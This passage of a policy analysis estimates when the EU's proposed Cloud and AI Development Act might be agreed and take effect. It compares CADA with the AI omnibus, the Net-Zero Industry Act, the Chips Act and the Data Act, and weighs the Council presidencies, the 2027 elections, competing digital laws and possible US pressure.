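The Committee of the Regions is less far along. Its rapporteur, René Jansen, held a stakeholder consultation to prepare the opinion. The Digital Networks Act, a proposed reform of EU telecoms law, gives a rough guide to timing. The Commission proposed it in January 2026. According to a Council of the EU (2026) note, the EESC's opinion was expected on 17 June and the Committee of the Regions' on 13 October, nearly nine months after the proposal. At that pace, the Committee of the Regions would adopt its opinion on CADA in late February 2027,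 which could still influence Parliament's amendments if the lead committee has not voted by then. Regional and local authorities buy cloud services and often issue building permits, so MEPs may be particularly interested in the opinion's views on zones and the cost of changing providers.

### How long did similar laws take?

The table shows how many days four earlier laws took and adds each number to 3 June 2026, when the Commission proposed CADA. The AI omnibus is the part of the Digital Omnibus that amends the EU's AI Act.

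| Law | Proposed | Political agreement | Entry into force | CADA at the same pace: agreement | CADA at the same pace: entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI omnibus | 19 November 2025 | 7 May 2026 (169 days) | Unconfirmed | 19 November 2026 | Not calculable |
| Net-Zero Industry Act | 16 March 2023 | 6 February 2024 (327 days) | 29 June 2024 (471 days) | 26 April 2027 | 17 September 2027 |
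| First Chips Act | 8 February 2022 | 18 April 2023 (434 days) | 21 September 2023 (590 days) | 11 August 2027 | 14 January 2028 |
| Data Act | 23 February 2022 | 27 June 2023 (489 days) | 11 January 2024 (687 days) | 5 October 2027 | 20 April 2028 |

The AI omnibus is a poor guide to CADA's timetable, and CADA has already taken longer. The omnibus made limited changes to an existing law, and its negotiators had a real deadline, the start of the AI Act's high-risk duties in August 2026. The Council had its mandate by 13 March, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Even so, the talks broke down once, when 12 hours of negotiation ended without a deal on 29 April, as Bracy reported in *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*. The obstacle was the treatment of products that EU safety law already covers, according to Loyens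 & Loeff's *Digital omnibus on AI agreement*.

The negotiators then reached a deal within about a week. Member states' ambassadors confirmed it on 13 May, as Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* reported, and Parliament approved it on 16 June. The changes were to take effect on the third day after publication. A deadline can evidently force a quick compromise, but a delay to CADA would have no comparable consequence, because public authorities would go on buying cloud services under the present rules.

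**The Net-Zero Industry Act**, which supports the manufacture of clean technology, is closest to CADA in content. Like CADA, it speeds up permits, lets governments designate favoured areas, and makes public buyers consider more than price. But its negotiators were rushing to respond to large American subsidies for clean technology and to finish before the European elections of June 2024. CADA's negotiators face no European election until 2029, so April 2027 looks too early for an agreement.

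**The first Chips Act** also aimed to make Europe less dependent on foreign technology. A worldwide chip shortage had stopped production at European car factories, which made governments keen to act. They argued more about money than about which companies to exclude. CADA has almost no money of its own, but it raises the dispute over ownership that member states failed for years to settle in the EUCS. The Chips Act's pace is therefore plausible for CADA, but perhaps a little optimistic.

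**The Data Act** is probably the best guide. It covers cloud services, and its negotiators had to decide how providers should respond when foreign governments demand data. It was also a long, technical law without a fixed deadline. An agreement on 5 October 2027 would fall just inside the target quarter. However, CADA would exclude some providers because of who owns them, which is more divisive than the Data Act's limits on what foreign governments can obtain from a provider and could take longer to agree.

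For the Net-Zero Industry Act, the Chips Act and the Data Act, Parliament and the Council took between about nine and 13 months from the proposal to prepare their negotiating mandates. The trilogues then took only two or three months. At the same pace, CADA's mandates would be ready between late February and early July 2027. If they are still missing in October 2027, an agreement by the end of the year will be unlikely.

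Some digital laws take much longer. The political agreement on the original AI Act took almost 32 months, partly because chatbots became popular during the negotiations and the legislators had to add rules for the models behind them. At that pace, there would be no political agreement on CADA until January 2029. Parliament would then have only a few months to vote before the European elections due that June.

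### Lithuania, Greece and the elections of 2027

Lithuania takes over the Council presidency on 1 January 2027. On 1 December, its transport minister, Juras Taminskas, presented its telecommunications priorities, which include a common EU telecoms market, competitiveness, satellite connectivity and stronger cybersecurity. The ministry's press release does not mention CADA. This is weak evidence that the act is a low priority, because "competitiveness" could easily include it and the full presidency programme will contain more detail. But Lithuania has a more urgent task. It wants to conclude talks with Parliament on satellite services quickly because the operators' current licences expire in May 2027.

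In January, halfway through its five-year term, Parliament will elect its president and redistribute committee posts, which will also interrupt work on the act. A rapporteur can normally keep a file, but some shadow rapporteurs and committee coordinators may change, and their successors need time to learn the subject.

Greece holds the presidency from July to December 2027 and would have to conclude the trilogues for the institutions to meet their target. Its plans for the act are unconfirmed. Greece was due to hold a general election by summer 2027, close to the start of its presidency. A new government can chair meetings from its first day because national officials do most of the work, but its ministers may need some weeks before they can broker a difficult compromise.

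If there is no deal by the end of 2027, the talks will pass to Italy's Council presidency. Italy would then draft compromises on levels that could rule out some of the hybrid cloud services its own public bodies may use. Any compromise would still need a qualified majority, and other governments could reject a draft they considered biased.

The French presidential election in spring 2027 matters more for the act's content than for its timing. Emmanuel Macron cannot stand again, and his successor could change the government and its instructions to French negotiators. France has asked for the strongest European preference of any government with a known position. Little would change if the next president kept that demand, but if he or she objected to giving the Commission power over national risk assessments, France might become harder to satisfy while remaining just as critical of American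 providers.

The election could also delay the negotiations before the result is known. French ministers may avoid concessions during the campaign, and other governments may prefer to wait to see whom they will negotiate with. The Council can adopt a general approach without France, but that would be risky on a subject that France has led for years. Spain, Italy and Poland were also due to hold general elections by the end of 2027, and any blocking minority without Germany or France would probably need at least one of them.

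### Competing digital laws

The same ministers, officials and members of Parliament have several other laws to finish. The roadmap gives these targets for the main digital ones:

| Law | Proposed | Target for agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Digital euro | Second quarter of 2023 | End of 2026 |
| European Business Wallet | Fourth quarter of 2025 | End of 2026 |
| Revised Cybersecurity Act | First quarter of 2026 | End of 2026 |
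| Chips Act 2.0 | Second quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2027 |
| Quantum Act | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Digital Networks Act | First quarter of 2026 | Fourth quarter of 2027 |
| Cloud and AI Development Act | Second quarter of 2026 | Fourth quarter of 2027 |

The institutions gave the Chips Act 2.0 about half a year less time than CADA, although both belong to the same package. They may have expected CADA to be harder, or wanted to spread the work.

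The Digital Networks Act competes most directly with CADA for negotiating time. It has the same target quarter, and the Council's telecommunications working party is examining it. The Commission presented it there on 29 January 2026 and at three more meetings in February, before substantive negotiations began. CADA has more than 40 articles and technical annexes, so it will need many meetings too. A presidency can schedule extra meetings, but smaller member states often have only a few digital specialists in Brussels, who cannot prepare for negotiations on two long laws at once.

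The revised Cybersecurity Act could also delay CADA. Telecommunications ministers heard only a progress report on the cybersecurity package in June 2026, which left little time to agree on it by the end of the year. If the talks continue into 2027, they will take up part of Lithuania's presidency. The two laws also depend on each other. The Commission designed the Cybersecurity Act to address supply chain risks and CADA to give public buyers access to sovereign services. Governments that want a clear link between the two may refuse to settle CADA's rules on foreign software until they know which suppliers the Cybersecurity Act would exclude.

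An early deal on the Cybersecurity Act would help the CADA talks by freeing officials to work on them. It might also settle how the EU identifies a high-risk country or supplier, an approach negotiators could then adapt for cloud services. An early deal on the public procurement act, which industry ministers debated on 3 December, could remove the argument over Article 32 from the CADA talks.

### Could American pressure delay the act?

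The United States has no formal role in the procedure, but it can make governments hesitate. Parliament's researchers link growing US pressure on EU digital rules to a White House directive of February 2025, in which President Trump raised the possibility of tariffs in response to foreign taxes and regulations affecting American technology companies. A similar threat against CADA would be most effective before the Council adopts its general approach, because an exporting member state could still ask for more time or a softer ownership rule without breaking an existing agreement.

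The pressure could also come through the Commission, which negotiates trade for the whole EU. It can withdraw a proposal during the first reading or encourage the legislators to accept a compromise. Withdrawal is unlikely, because the act is central to the Commission's sovereignty package and Parliament and the Council had both asked for it. A less visible concession would be to make it easier for the Commission to approve the United States under Article 18. This could speed up the Council's work by reassuring governments that want to keep the market open, but it would make Parliament harder to convince.

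American threats may instead strengthen the case for the act. Its supporters argue that Europe is too exposed to decisions made in Washington, and a tariff aimed at European cloud rules would give them another example. An interruption of service to a European authority would give them a stronger one. As of 6 December 2026, no American tariff or trade case directed at CADA is confirmed.

### When would the duties begin?

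The act enters into force some months after a political agreement, and its duties begin only after that. The three comparable laws with a confirmed date entered into force 144 days (Net-Zero Industry Act), 156 days (Chips Act) and 198 days (Data Act) after agreement.

The next table applies the proposal's own deadlines to three possible agreements: an early one at the end of Lithuania's presidency, one in mid-December 2027, and a late one at the end of June 2028. All the dates are estimates and assume that the act enters into force about five to six months after the agreement and that Parliament and the Council leave the deadlines unchanged.

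| Event | Agreement in June 2027 | Agreement in December 2027 | Agreement in June 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry into force | 1 December 2027 | 1 June 2028 | 1 January 2029 |
| Member states designate their first acceleration zones (six months) | 1 June 2028 | 1 December 2028 | 1 July 2029 |
| Member states adopt national cloud and AI strategies (one year) | 1 December 2028 | 1 June 2029 | 1 January 2030 |
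| Member states complete their first sovereignty risk assessments (one year) | 1 December 2028 | 1 June 2029 | 1 January 2030 |
| They send the results to the Commission (three more months) | 1 March 2029 | 1 September 2029 | 1 April 2030 |
| Authorities finish changing to a suitable service (12 months after the assessment) | 1 December 2029 | 1 June 2030 | 1 January 2031 |

A government could act before these deadlines. Even before the act becomes law, it could look for a zone with spare grid capacity or list its most sensitive cloud services. The Netherlands, which is revising its cloud policy anyway, could do much of the work in advance.

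The deadline for the risk assessments is the one most likely to be missed. Governments must use a method that the Commission has yet to issue. If the Commission took nine months to issue it, governments would have only three months of their one-year period left to review thousands of public services. Parliament and the Council could avoid the problem by starting the year when the method is adopted.

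Providers also need time to qualify. For levels 2 to 4, the national authorities' two 60-day review periods could add about four months on top of the audit, and more if the home country's authority pauses its review. If few services have qualified by the time the first assessments are complete, many authorities may rely on the exception for when no suitable service is on the register.

The dates matter for contracts that authorities are signing now. Suppose a police force signs a four-year contract with an American provider in January 2027, and its government later decides the service needs level 3. The force might have to leave the contract about a year early if Parliament and the Council agree the act in June 2027, but could let it run out if they agree it in June 2028. A clause allowing early termination would be a cheap precaution, although the force would still have to pay to move its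 data and retrain staff.

New data centres would take longer. Under the early agreement, a company that applied as soon as a zone opened in June 2028 might not get its permit until June 2029. Construction would take another one to two years, so the data centre would open between mid-2030 and mid-2031, or between mid-2031 and mid-2032 under the late agreement. The Commission wants to triple capacity between 2031 and 2033, so delaying the law by a year would leave the zones much less time to contribute.
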